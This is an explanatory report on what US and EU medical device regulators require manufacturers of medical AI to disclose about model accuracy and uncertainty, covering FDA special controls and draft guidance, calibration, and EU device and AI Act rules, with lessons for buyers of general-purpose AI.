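# What Regulators of Medical AI Require About Model Uncertainty, and What Transfers to General-Purpose AI Procurement

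## How is medical AI regulated, and what kinds of uncertainty matter?

Medical AI is software that uses a statistical model, usually one trained on past patient records or images, to help detect, predict or treat disease. Many countries regulate much of it as a medical device, under the same laws that cover pacemakers and blood tests. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews these devices itself. In the European Union, member states designate independent organizations, called notified bodies, to review and certify them. The FDA authorized its first AI-enabled device in 1995 and had authorized about 1,450 by June 2026, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

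Medical AI models make mistakes, and clinicians have to act on their answers one patient at a time. Device regulators have therefore had to ask what a manufacturer must prove about a model's reliability and what the user needs to know about a single answer. Organizations that buy general-purpose AI (models offered for many tasks that the developer does not specify in advance, such as large language models) now face similar questions, with much less law to guide them.

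### When software counts as a medical device

Under US law, software is generally a medical device if its manufacturer intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, whatever technique it uses. A model that looks for disease in retinal photographs is therefore a device. The Congressional Research Service explains that the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded software for running a health care facility, encouraging a healthy lifestyle, keeping patient records, and storing or displaying certain data. A model that schedules operating rooms is therefore not a device. The act also excluded some clinical decision support software, which gives recommendations to health professionals, but only if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation.

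European law defines medical devices similarly. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would revise the EU's device rules, describes a device as any instrument or software that the manufacturer intends for a medical purpose in humans. These purposes include prediction and prognosis as well as diagnosis.

Regulators review a device for its intended use, meaning the purpose, users, patients and setting for which the manufacturer offers it. This matters because measuring an error rate requires a defined task and a defined group of patients.

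### The US routes to market

US law sorts medical devices by risk into Class I (low), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). General controls, such as reporting adverse events and running a quality management system, apply to all three classes. Most AI devices are in Class II, and most reached the market through 510(k) clearance.

To clear a device through a 510(k), the manufacturer has to show that it is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a similar device already legally on the market. FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)* defines that phrase as meaning as safe and effective as the predicate. Under FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), an AI device can be equivalent to one without AI if the two share an intended use and the AI raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. The average submission now runs to more than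 1,000 pages, more than twice the 2009 average, according to FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*. But the standard is still relative, so much depends on what the FDA asked of the predicate.

A novel device has no predicate, so the law automatically puts it in Class III, whatever its risk. FDA's *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021) sets out De Novo classification, which lets novel devices of low or moderate risk leave Class III. The manufacturer proposes a class and, for Class II, special controls, which are binding conditions for that type of device. It must show that these controls are enough to assure safety and effectiveness. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new device type in regulation, and the device can serve as a predicate for later ones. If the FDA declines, the device stays in Class III and the manufacturer may not sell it, according to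 FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*.

Class III devices go through premarket approval, which the FDA describes as the most rigorous kind of submission. The manufacturer must demonstrate safety and effectiveness without relying on any comparison.

Retinal software shows how De Novo and 510(k) connect. In 2018, FDA authorized IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, through De Novo. *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* records the new device type this created, "retinal diagnostic software device". Two years later, a competitor, Eyenuk, needed only a 510(k) for its product of the same type, according to a copy of the FDA record at Innolitics. Eyenuk also had to meet the conditions FDA had written for IDx-DR.

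### The European route

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation, which took effect in May 2021, has four risk classes (I, IIa, IIb and III). A notified body must assess any device above class I before the manufacturer can attach the CE marking and sell it. The European Commission reported that member states had designated 51 notified bodies under the regulation by December 2025, and its evaluation found that these bodies' assessment practices differ.

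Software has its own classification rule, Rule 11. According to the text quoted by the consultancy Johner Institute, software that informs diagnostic or therapeutic decisions is in class IIa at least. The class rises to IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration of health or a surgical intervention, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A diagnostic model therefore always has to pass assessment by a notified body. The class depends on how severe the harm from an error could be, not on how often the model errs.

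The existing rules still apply while the Commission's proposal to simplify them is under negotiation. Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to the Council of the European Union. The EU's AI Act will add duties for most AI medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox.

### Which documents bind

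Documents on the reliability of medical AI range from acts of Congress to checklists for journal articles, and they can look similar. The list below runs from most to least binding.

| Instrument | What it is | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Statute and regulation | Acts of Congress and the Code of Federal Regulations; in Europe, the Medical Devices Regulation | Binds every manufacturer in scope |
| Special controls | Conditions within US regulation for one type of Class II device | Bind manufacturers of that type only |
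| Guidance | A regulator's published view of how to satisfy the law | Does not bind; another approach is open if it satisfies the law |
| Consensus standards | Technical norms from standards organizations, some of which the FDA formally recognizes | Voluntary; a manufacturer can declare conformity to support its submission |
| Reporting guidelines | Checklists for research papers, such as TRIPOD+AI for clinical prediction models | No force in device law; medical journals ask authors to follow them |

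The special controls contain the most concrete binding requirements for AI. The eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, lists the controls for retinal software, which require the manufacturer to measure sensitivity (the share of diseased patients the device finds), specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) and predictive values (the shares of positive and negative results that are right). The manufacturer must give a confidence interval for each figure, and the labeling must also include intervals. The controls in the eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* require proof that clinicians read images better with the device than without it. Their labeling rules also cover situations in which the device may fail, such as poor image quality.

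FDA guidance uses "should" for what the agency recommends but does not require. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Good guidance practices* (2019) forbids words such as "must" and "shall" in guidance unless they describe existing law, so a reader can tell whether most FDA sentences state a requirement or a recommendation by the verb alone. Guidance still carries weight in practice because FDA staff may depart from it only with a justification and a supervisor's agreement. Manufacturers therefore probably find it easier to follow the guidance than to propose something else.

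Draft guidance carries less weight than final guidance. The FDA's January 2025 document on AI devices is a draft marked "Not for Implementation," and Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency hopes to finalize it in the fiscal year that began in October 2026. European guidance is also not binding.

None of this limits a private buyer. A buyer and vendor can agree to make a regulator's recommendation a contractual obligation, so buyers have reason to read the nonbinding documents too.

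### Three kinds of uncertainty

People often use "the uncertainty of the model" to mean several things that have different causes and different remedies. An imaginary device that reads retinal photographs illustrates three of them. In its clinical test, the device finds 90 of 100 patients who have the disease. For one new patient, it shows "70%". The eye specialists who decided which test patients had the disease disagreed about some of them.

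The 90% is an estimate from a limited sample. Another hundred patients might have given 86, or 93. A confidence interval expresses this sampling uncertainty, and one common method, the Wilson interval, computes it from the observed share p̂, the number of patients n and a constant z, which is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p̂ = 0.9 and n = 100, this gives 82.6% to 94.5%. If the device had found 900 of 1,000, the interval would narrow to 88.0% to 91.7%. In a subgroup where it found 9 of 10, the interval would widen to 59.6% to 98.2%. The width of intervals from small samples is a good argument for the requirement in the eCFR rule on cancer software that test data include enough cases from important patient groups to characterize an interval for each.

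The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Photographs of one person's two eyes are not independent, so a manufacturer who counts them as two patients will usually get an interval that is too narrow. The special controls for retinal software do not allow manufacturers to assume independence unless they can justify it.

The 70% is a confidence output, which means anything a model shows about how likely its answer for one case is to be right, such as a probability, a score or a warning. It concerns a single patient, and a narrower interval around the 90% would not settle that patient's case. Sensitivity cannot replace a confidence output because it is the share of ill patients that the device flags, whereas a clinician who sees a flag wants to know whether that patient is ill.

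Suppose a device flags 90% of ill patients and clears 90% of healthy ones. Among 1,000 people of whom 100 are ill, it flags 90 ill people and 90 healthy ones, so a positive result is right half the time. Where only 10 in 1,000 are ill, the same device, with the same 90% in its labeling, flags 9 ill people and 99 healthy ones, so a positive result is right about 8% of the time.

Researchers call uncertainty aleatoric when it comes from the case itself, since an early lesion can look just like a harmless spot, and epistemic when it comes from the model, whose training data may have included few similar eyes. Lechuga López, Elsharief and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning in Healthcare*, list deployment in a different hospital as a source of uncertainty and note that clinical applications do not commonly use methods for quantifying uncertainty.

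The specialists' disagreement affects the reference standard, which is the best available determination of the truth for a case and, in medical imaging, is often a panel's opinion. The research program in FDA's *Evaluation Methods for Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices* treats this as an open technical problem because subjective expert review can make the reference standard highly variable, and that variability combines with the other uncertainties in a device's output.

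The effect can be large, even when the device and the photographs stay the same. Suppose a second panel re-reads the 100 diseased cases and judges eight of them healthy. The device's sensitivity becomes 89.1% (82 of 92) if it had flagged all eight, or 97.8% (90 of 92) if it had missed them all, and the second figure lies outside the original confidence interval. Enrolling more patients does not fix this, but using more readers per case can help, as can a more objective test, such as following patients until the disease becomes evident. Binding rules sometimes address this. For example, the eCFR requires makers of devices that detect strabismus (misaligned eyes) to test them against a "clearly defined reference standard".

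### Calibration and discrimination

A stated 70% can be wrong in a way that no single patient reveals, because the patient either has the disease or does not. The check needs a group. Let Y be 1 if a patient has the disease and 0 if not, and let p be the probability that the model states. The model has calibration if

P(Y = 1 | stated p) = p

for every value of p that it states. Of all the patients who get "70%", 70% should turn out to have the disease.

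The other two kinds of uncertainty also affect calibration. If 70 of 100 patients given a 70% risk prove ill, the 95% Wilson interval for the true share runs from 60.4% to 78.1%, so a study this small cannot distinguish a well-calibrated 70% from one that should be 62%. Y is whatever the reference standard recorded, so a model that perfectly matches a panel's verdicts will reproduce any mistakes the panel made.

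Discrimination is how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, regardless of how accurate its probabilities are. It is usually measured as the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

A model can do perfectly on calibration and badly on discrimination, or the reverse. If a disease affects 10% of a population and a model gives every person "10%", the model is perfectly calibrated, because 10% of the people who get that number are ill. It is also useless, because it cannot distinguish ill people from healthy ones, and its discrimination is 0.5. A model that gives every ill person "2%" and every healthy person "1%" ranks them perfectly, but a clinician who takes the 2% at face value will send home a patient who is certain to be ill. A buyer who sees only a discrimination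 figure cannot tell whether the model's probabilities are accurate.

Calibration drift is the loss of calibration over time or between sites as patients, data or practice change. Abstention means a model gives no output for a case, and coverage is the share of cases for which it does give one. Deferral means passing a case to a human, who decides it. A device can abstain without deferring, for instance if it returns "image quality too low" and nobody is assigned to examine the patient instead.

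## Must a device in the United States say how sure it is?

No general rule in the United States requires a medical AI device to show how likely its answer for a particular patient is to be right. For some types of device, binding special controls require the manufacturer to give confidence intervals, but these intervals describe average performance. The FDA discusses the uncertainty of device outputs in its nonbinding January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, but most of the figures it requests there are also averages.

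A manufacturer may therefore sell a device that reports only "disease present" or "disease not likely", if the device meets the rules for its type and satisfies the FDA's reviewers. The FDA notes in the draft that reviewers may request any further information they need to evaluate a submission. A reviewer could ask one manufacturer for evidence about uncertain outputs, even though no published rule requires manufacturers to supply it.

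### Precision studies

The FDA wants information about the uncertainty of a device's output because it helps reviewers interpret that output. The draft suggests quantifying the uncertainty with a precision study, in which testers measure the same patient several times. The study measures repeatability if the same operator uses the same device each time, and reproducibility if the operators or devices differ.

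Suppose a device scores retinal photographs from 0 to 1 and refers anyone who scores above 0.65. A technician photographs one patient three times and gets 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80. FDA recommends summarizing precision with the standard deviation and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). Here the mean is 0.70 and the standard deviation is 0.10, so the coefficient of variation is about 14%. This variation matters because the device would not have referred the patient based on the first photograph alone.

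This can happen even if the software returns the same score every time it reads the same file, because focus, lighting and the position of the eye change from one photograph to the next. The draft gives the example of phone apps that analyze skin lesions, whose models may be sensitive to small shifts in the image.

But a precision study does not compare the device's scores with the reference standard. If all three photographs had scored 0.70, the standard deviation would be zero even if the patient were healthy, so a device that is consistently wrong will do well in the study. The study also takes place before the device goes on sale, and the manufacturer reports a summary of it. A clinician who later sees a score of 0.70 does not learn how much that patient's score would change with another photograph.

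FDA accepts that some devices cannot have a precision study. Repeated X-rays may harm the patient, and a blood pressure monitor cannot measure the same true value twice because the pressure keeps changing. If no statute, regulation or guidance specifies a precision study for a device type, the draft says only that one can help.

### Labeling, public summaries and model cards

Binding US law requires a device's labeling to contain adequate directions for safe use, but it does not mention confidence or probability. In its draft guidance, FDA suggests that clear information about the model and its performance could be one way to comply, and recommends what to include.

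The labeling should explain what the model's output means and how the manufacturer intends people to use it. It should give performance measures such as sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, with confidence intervals, and break performance down by patient group, site and equipment. It should describe known limitations, even those too minor to justify a formal warning. The FDA's example is a model trained on only a few patients with a rare form of a disease, which a clinician might want to know when the model suggests that diagnosis.

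Some devices let a hospital choose the operating point, the threshold at which a score becomes a positive result. For these devices, the draft recommends labeling that gives the performance at each setting and tells users how to check which setting is active. This is useful because hospitals may choose different thresholds. If one hospital refers patients who score above 0.3 and another refers those above 0.7, "positive" means something quite different in each, and a clinician who moves between them could easily miss the change.

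The draft does not recommend that every device show a confidence output, but a manufacturer that chooses to show one has more recommendations to follow. The labeling should explain any extra measure or graphic that adds context to the output, and the manufacturer should validate every output by a method suited to its type. FDA also asks manufacturers to test explanations and visualizations, because poorly designed ones can significantly mislead users. These requests are sensible, but they probably give some manufacturers a reason not to show confidence, since they have less to validate if the device shows only "positive".

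For most authorized devices, a summary of the submission becomes public. The draft recommends that this summary describe the "statistical confidence level of predictions", along with any other measures of uncertainty, "as applicable". A manufacturer could reasonably read the first phrase in two ways. In statistics, a confidence level normally belongs to an interval, like the 95% in "95% confidence interval", and the interval usually describes a measured average. But the word "predictions" suggests a confidence level for each individual output.

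The draft also includes an example of a model card, a short structured description of a model. The example covers accuracy with 95% confidence intervals, the reproducibility of the outputs, known failure modes, and situations where the inputs will not resemble the development data. The last would help a clinician know when to distrust the device. But FDA does not require a model card or any particular format for one.

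### The FDA's worked example

The draft ends with a fictional public summary, which is the best evidence of what the FDA would accept. The imaginary device reads a ten-second electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) and screens for "Disease X", a thickening of the heart wall. It returns one of three messages, without a probability: the disease is present and the patient needs further evaluation, the disease is unlikely but the clinician should use judgment, or the recording failed a quality check.

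FDA supposes a test on 25,000 patients from five health systems, of whom 5,000 have the disease. The device finds 4,200 of them and wrongly flags 3,400 healthy people. Its results look like this:

| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 84% | 82.9% to 85% |
| Specificity | 83% | 82.5% to 83.5% |
| Share of positive results that are right | 55.3% | 54.1% to 56.4% |
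| Share of negative results that are right | 95.4% | 95.1% to 95.7% |

The study succeeds only if its confidence intervals lie wholly above thresholds the manufacturer set in advance: 75% for sensitivity and 50% for the share of positive results that are correct. The device passes both tests. A device with the same 84% sensitivity in a study of 50 ill patients would fail, because its Wilson interval would start at about 71.5%. The FDA generally does not accept a primary analysis that ignores this sampling uncertainty, so manufacturers have a strong reason to measure it well.

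The intervals are much less useful to the clinician. A clinician who reads the summary learns that about 55% of positive results are right, and will apply that figure to every patient who gets one. But if half of those patients have a 30% chance of disease and the other half have an 80% chance, the average is still 55% and both groups get the same message. If the model computes a score before producing a message, as many classifiers do, the device may contain some of the information that separates the two groups without displaying it.

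The example also suggests that "statistical confidence level of predictions" can be read as covering only average results. The fictional manufacturer gives confidence intervals for those averages and nothing about single cases. Its model card also omits the reproducibility of the outputs, which the draft elsewhere lists as something a model card may include. If FDA staff wrote this as an example of good disclosure, a real manufacturer could follow it closely without disclosing how sure the device is of any one answer.

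Even the averages are imprecise for small groups. Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander patients make up 0.3% of the fictional study, or 75 people. If 20% of them have the disease, as in the whole study, the reported sensitivity of 83.6% is based on about 15 patients, and its Wilson interval runs from roughly 59% to 95%. FDA left placeholders for the subgroup intervals and noted that real manufacturers should fill them in. It does not ask for subgroups large enough to support firm conclusions unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about those subgroups.

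In the example, the fictional manufacturer compares its device with an older one that also tells users whether the disease may be present and whether to investigate further, and concludes that the two outputs are similar. Because the 510(k) standard is equivalence to the older device, a manufacturer has little reason to show a probability if the older device never did.

### Will the draft become final?

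The FDA has moved the draft up its list of priorities. The plan of its device center, *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, put the final version on the B-list. According to the accompanying web page, *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)*, the A-list holds priorities and the B-list holds documents the center intends to publish "as resources permit". The document was still a draft when the fiscal year ended in September 2026.

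On October 1, 2026, the agency published its plan for fiscal 2027, which lists the final version among its top priorities, as Taylor reported. The plan also includes new draft guidance on generative AI. Being on the priority list makes publication more likely but does not guarantee it. One of the seven final documents on the new list was carried over from the year before.

The final text may also differ from the draft. McCarty (2025) reported in *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions* that two major trade associations considered the draft at least partly redundant with existing FDA guidance. If the agency shortens the document in response, it could trim or remove the passages on output uncertainty. A buyer who wants to use those passages should copy their wording into the contract rather than refer to "current FDA guidance".

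### What the binding rules require

An enforceable duty to state uncertainty would come from special controls. These differ in what they require about uncertainty, as the rules for four kinds of software show.

| Device type | Evidence about average performance | Other rules that bear on uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Software that diagnoses retinal disease | Confidence intervals for sensitivity, specificity and predictive values | Tests of how performance varies with the user and the camera; warnings about image quality |
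| Software that helps diagnose cancer in images | Enough test cases to characterize an interval for important patient groups | Labeling on situations in which the device may fail, such as poor images |
| Cardiovascular status indicators | Performance of every displayed parameter, with "appropriate confidence intervals" | Labeling on key assumptions and on use alongside other information |
| Predictive cardiovascular indicators | Validation on an independent data set | Evaluation of output consistency and of the risk that users misinterpret the output |

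The rule on cardiovascular status indicators comes closest to covering confidence outputs. These devices turn a patient's vital signs into an index of their current condition. According to FindLaw's *§ 21.870.2200 Adjunctive cardiovascular status indicator*, the labeling must give the device's measurement performance "for all presented parameters", along with the supporting evidence. The rule does not require the device to display a confidence score, but if it did display one, the FDA could argue that the score is a presented parameter and that the manufacturer must show how well it performs.

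FDA's *Medical Devices; Cardiovascular Devices; Classification of the Adjunctive Predictive Cardiovascular Indicator* (2022) put these indicators, which estimate what will happen to a patient next, in Class II. AGORA's *21 CFR § 870.2210 ("Adjunctive predictive cardiovascular indicator")*, an entry in a database of AI laws, summarizes the controls. The manufacturer must verify the algorithm's calculations, validate the algorithm on independent data, and assess whether users might misinterpret the output. The last requirement matters because a clinician could easily mistake a risk index of 70 for a 70% chance of an event. A manufacturer could make that mistake less likely by showing a true probability, but it could also do so with training or a clearer label.

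None of these four rules requires the device to tell the clinician how likely its answer for one patient is to be right. Instead, they rely partly on restricting what the clinician may do with the answer. Under the definition in Innolitics' *21 CFR 870.2210*, a predictive cardiovascular indicator is for use with other vital signs and patient information, and the manufacturer may not offer it as a device that directs therapy on its own. Similarly, the FDA entry for software that predicts or diagnoses sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) states that clinicians should not use it as the sole determining factor.

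This safeguard depends on the clinician having other evidence and already knowing how much weight to give the device. If a doctor's examination suggests that a patient is fine but the sepsis software raises an alarm, the doctor has to decide which to believe. The instruction to consider both does little to help with that decision, but an accurate probability might help.

### When a probability makes software a device

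For some software, showing a probability has affected whether the FDA regulates it. The Cures Act excludes some decision support software from regulation as a medical device, and developers have an interest in qualifying. Software that analyzes medical images cannot qualify, whatever it displays, so the effect of showing a probability matters most for tools that draw on patient records.

In its 2022 guidance on decision support, the FDA treated a patient-specific risk score or probability for a particular disease as a device output. Some developers had assumed that predicting a disease was different from diagnosing it. Silcox, quoted in MedTech Dive, gave the example of developers who could say they were only predicting that a patient would develop sepsis. She understood the FDA to mean that a risk score is still a device.

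Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer who advises companies on FDA rules, told MedTech Dive that the agency's argument was partly about automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when they should not. A single number for a patient can look authoritative, and a clinician may find it harder to check than a list of options with reasons. The concern had some basis, since a Michigan Medicine study cited by MedTech Dive had found that a sepsis tool from Epic, a large supplier of health records software, performed worse than advertised. The tool had no FDA clearance at the time.

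Under the 2022 policy, showing a patient-specific probability could bring software under device law, even though such a probability is one of the main ways to convey a model's uncertainty. A developer who replaced "12% risk of sepsis" with a list of tests to consider might have avoided FDA review while giving the clinician less information about uncertainty.

According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 guidance, including the current chairman of the Senate committee that oversees health policy, argued that it imposed conditions that had no basis in the statute and held back innovation. The FDA replaced the guidance on January 6, 2026, and the new version omits the sentence that treated risk scores as device outputs.

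The FDA also relaxed its position on software that gives a single recommendation. Covington explains that the agency will now exercise enforcement discretion when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions for exclusion. This means the FDA does not intend to apply device requirements, even though the software may legally be a device. The agency can change such a policy more easily than Congress can change a statute.

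Even with the sentence deleted, a risk score is exempt only if it meets the statutory conditions, including that a health professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. A score from a model that nobody can inspect may fail that condition. But developers now have less reason to hide a probability, and some of the probabilities they show will come from software that the FDA has never reviewed. A hospital that buys such software cannot assume that anyone outside the company has checked the numbers.

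### Source attributes in health records software

A separate set of federal rules covers some software that the FDA does not review. The US health department's Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology certifies electronic health records products. Certification is voluntary, but many hospitals and doctors need certified products to meet the terms of Medicare payment programs, so large suppliers seek it.

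The office's HTI-1 rule, published in January 2024, applies to certified products that include predictive tools. From January 2025, it required developers to give users access to 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply. These are facts about how the tool works and how its developer tested it, including its purpose, its type of output, uses the developer cautions against, its training data, and measures of validity and fairness in test data.

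The list is close to what a careful buyer would ask for, and it applies whether or not the tool is a medical device. However, it too concerns the model as a whole. A developer has to disclose that the output is a prediction and how valid the model proved in testing, but does not have to attach a measure of confidence to each prediction.

In December 2025 the office proposed removing the source attribute requirements as part of HTI-5, a deregulatory package. A buyer who wants this information would do better to write the list of attributes into a contract than to rely on certification.

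### What manufacturers disclose

Audits of public FDA documents suggest that many manufacturers have disclosed less than the draft recommends. *How Medical AI Devices Are Evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) examined 130 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2015 to 2020. The public documents omitted the sample size of the test for 59 devices (45%) and did not report an evaluation at more than one site for 93 (72%). Only 17 devices had public results for demographic subgroups.

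Without the sample size, a reader who sees "90% sensitivity" cannot work out an interval. Among the devices that did report a size, the median test had 300 patients. If 20% of those patients were ill, a measured sensitivity of 90% would have a Wilson interval from about 80% to 95%, so the device might miss anywhere from one ill patient in twenty to one in five.

A larger audit found similar gaps. *A Scoping Review of Reporting Gaps in FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) covered 692 devices authorized from 1995 to 2023. Detailed performance results were available for 46.1% of the devices. The documents for 81.6% did not report the ages of the people studied, and only 3.6% reported race or ethnicity. A hospital that serves mostly older patients would often have been unable to tell from these documents whether the manufacturer had tested the device on older people.

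Neither team counted how many devices show a confidence output, and both audits cover devices authorized before the January 2025 draft. Both relied on public documents, so manufacturers may have given the FDA or their customers more information than the figures suggest. The figures are better evidence of what a buyer can find out without asking than of how well manufacturers tested their products.

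### Should the FDA require it?

In *Second Opinion Needed*, Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) argued that medical models should routinely report how uncertain each prediction is. They wrote that developers often neglect this uncertainty, and that estimating it would let a model abstain when the uncertainty is too high. They also expected the estimates to help clinicians trust a model to the right degree. Their argument is strongest for patients unlike those in the training data, because a model that performs well on average may do poorly on them, and a clinician may not realize that a patient differs from the training data.

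The main difficulty with a mandate is that the FDA would have to define an adequate estimate. Statisticians agree on how to calculate an interval for a sensitivity of 90%, but they have no equally settled way to check whether a figure of 70% for one patient is reliable. Different methods can give different answers for the same patient, and the FDA's research program on evaluating AI devices is still developing ways to assess them. If a rule required a number before anyone could test it properly, devices might display precise-looking figures that mislead people.

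FDA also cautions in the draft that telling users about a significant clinical risk may not adequately control it. If a device performs badly in older patients, a low confidence score beside each result may warn the clinician but does not help the patient get a correct diagnosis.

These objections count against requiring every device to show a confidence output, but much less against requiring evidence for the confidence outputs that manufacturers already choose to show. The FDA could add that second requirement to the special controls for a device type without prescribing how the model should calculate its probabilities, because a manufacturer can compare the stated probabilities with outcomes in groups of patients.

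## What do regulators elsewhere ask about confidence and accuracy?

European Union law requires manufacturers of diagnostic AI to state how accurate their devices are, but it does not require a device to show how likely its answer for one patient is to be right. The EU's AI Act will require more disclosure about accuracy from August 2028, but it does not require that either. Regulators in Canada, the UK and the US have published joint principles that deal with uncertainty more directly, but they are not binding.

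### Accuracy under the EU device rules

Annex I of the Medical Devices Regulation sets general safety and performance requirements. Under Section 15.1, diagnostic and measuring devices must provide "sufficient accuracy, precision and stability" for their purpose, and "the limits of accuracy shall be indicated by the manufacturer". In measurement, accuracy is closeness to the true value, and precision is how closely repeated measurements agree.

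This wording suits an instrument like a thermometer. If the manufacturer states it is accurate to within 0.2 °C, a nurse who reads 38.0 °C knows the patient's temperature is probably between 37.8 and 38.2 °C. The manufacturer worked out the limit from many tests, but the nurse can apply it to a single reading.

Some medical AI also produces measurements. Suppose a program estimates ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat, and 95% of its estimates fall within 8 percentage points of the reference standard. A cardiologist who sees 45% then knows the true figure is probably between 37% and 53%. This range is useful because it includes values of 40% or less, which doctors commonly treat as reduced.

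But the program states the same limit for every patient. Suppose 99% of its estimates from clear scans fall within 8 points, but only 79% of its estimates from blurry scans do. If a fifth of scans are blurry, the overall figure is still 95%. The stated limit is then correct on average but too optimistic for patients with blurry scans.

A limit of accuracy is harder to define for a program that returns only "disease present", because that answer has no numerical margin of error. The closest equivalents are sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, which describe groups of patients. A manufacturer that reports them could reasonably argue that it has met Section 15.1.

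Section 17.1 requires software to ensure "repeatability, reliability and performance" in line with its intended use. As in the FDA's precision studies, repeatability does not establish accuracy, because a program can give the same wrong answer every time.

Annex I also requires the manufacturer to tell users about residual risks, the risks that remain after it has made the device as safe as it can. It must present them as limitations, contraindications, precautions or warnings. A manufacturer that knows its software often fails on blurry scans may therefore have to warn users about this, but the software does not have to mark each blurry scan as doubtful.

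The EU has a separate regulation for in vitro diagnostics, which are tests on samples such as blood or tissue. Its Annex I is more specific about performance and requires manufacturers to support their claims on measures that include, where applicable, diagnostic sensitivity, specificity, predictive values and likelihood ratios. These measures are again averages. A program that checks tissue slides for cancer would normally come under this regulation, while one that checks X-rays would come under the Medical Devices Regulation, so similar programs can face differently worded rules.

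### What the AI Act adds

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which will include most AI medical devices. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The manufacturer must declare the level of accuracy, and the metrics it used, in the instructions for use.

Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe "any known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect the expected accuracy and, when appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. Where applicable, the instructions must also help the deployer, the organization that uses the system, to interpret its output. Article 14 deals separately with human oversight, including automation bias.

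The duty to describe circumstances that affect accuracy comes closest to helping with a single patient. Suppose a retinal device finds 90% of diseased eyes overall but only 75% of those with cataracts. If the instructions include the 75% figure, an eye doctor can give less weight to a negative result in a patient with cataracts. But the doctor has to notice the cataract and remember the instructions, and the manufacturer can only disclose problems it knows about or could foresee.

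Article 13 requires manufacturers to help users interpret a device's outputs, so if a device already shows a score, the manufacturer would probably have to explain whether the score is a probability. But if a device reports only "disease present", the manufacturer can comply by explaining that result equally clearly, without adding a score.

Article 15 also leaves the choice of metric open. It does not mention calibration, so a manufacturer could declare only its model's discrimination. Technical standards may narrow that choice. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran, 2025) reported that a European standards committee was working on accuracy and robustness and had planned a standard for evaluating the accuracy of computer vision. If these standards specify how to test stated probabilities, they could affect manufacturers more than Article 15 does.

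### How the two laws apply to one device

The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) announced joint guidance on the AI Act and the medical device rules, published in June 2025. The guidance comes from the Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents national device authorities, and the board that coordinates the AI Act. According to the consultancy OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), most AI devices that need review by a notified body are high-risk under the AI Act, but this does not change their class under the device rules. A manufacturer can use one quality management system and one set of technical documents for both laws if they meet the requirements of each.

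The device industry wanted a single set of rules. During negotiations over the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, the European Parliament supported moving AI requirements for devices into the device regulations. The Council, which represents member states, wanted the AI Act and the device regulations to apply in parallel, and its position prevailed, according to the trade association MedTech Europe.

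The resulting law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The regulation delays the high-risk duties for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, by a year, to 2 August 2028. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the Commission had proposed a conditional trigger for the start date, but the negotiators chose fixed dates. The European Parliament and Council justify the delay in the recitals partly by the late arrival of standards and national authorities.

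If a manufacturer lawfully puts one unit of a model on the market before that date, it can keep selling the model without meeting the high-risk duties until it makes a significant change to the design. A hospital could therefore buy an older model in 2029 without receiving the information that Article 13 requires, and the manufacturer would have a reason to avoid large updates.

The amended act also lets the Commission limit some duties, including those in Articles 13 and 15, where product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. A full exemption from the accuracy duties would be hard to justify for medical devices. Article 15 covers all high-risk systems, whereas Section 15.1 of the device rules covers only diagnostic and measuring devices, so it may not cover software that recommends a treatment. The device rules also lack an equally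 explicit duty to describe circumstances that may reduce accuracy.

### Could devices still leave the AI Act?

A second proposal could remove most of these duties before they begin. On 16 December 2025, the Commission published a plan to revise the device rules. The UK Government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* notes that the plan would also change the list of product laws in Annex I of the AI Act. According to Taylor Wessing, the device rules would become the main framework, and the AI Act would apply to devices only to a limited extent.

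Medical devices are in Section A of the list, where the AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to products in Section B, and Articles 13 and 15 are not among them. If medical devices moved to Section B, their manufacturers would have to make Article 13's accuracy disclosures only if the device rules, or later measures under them, required it.

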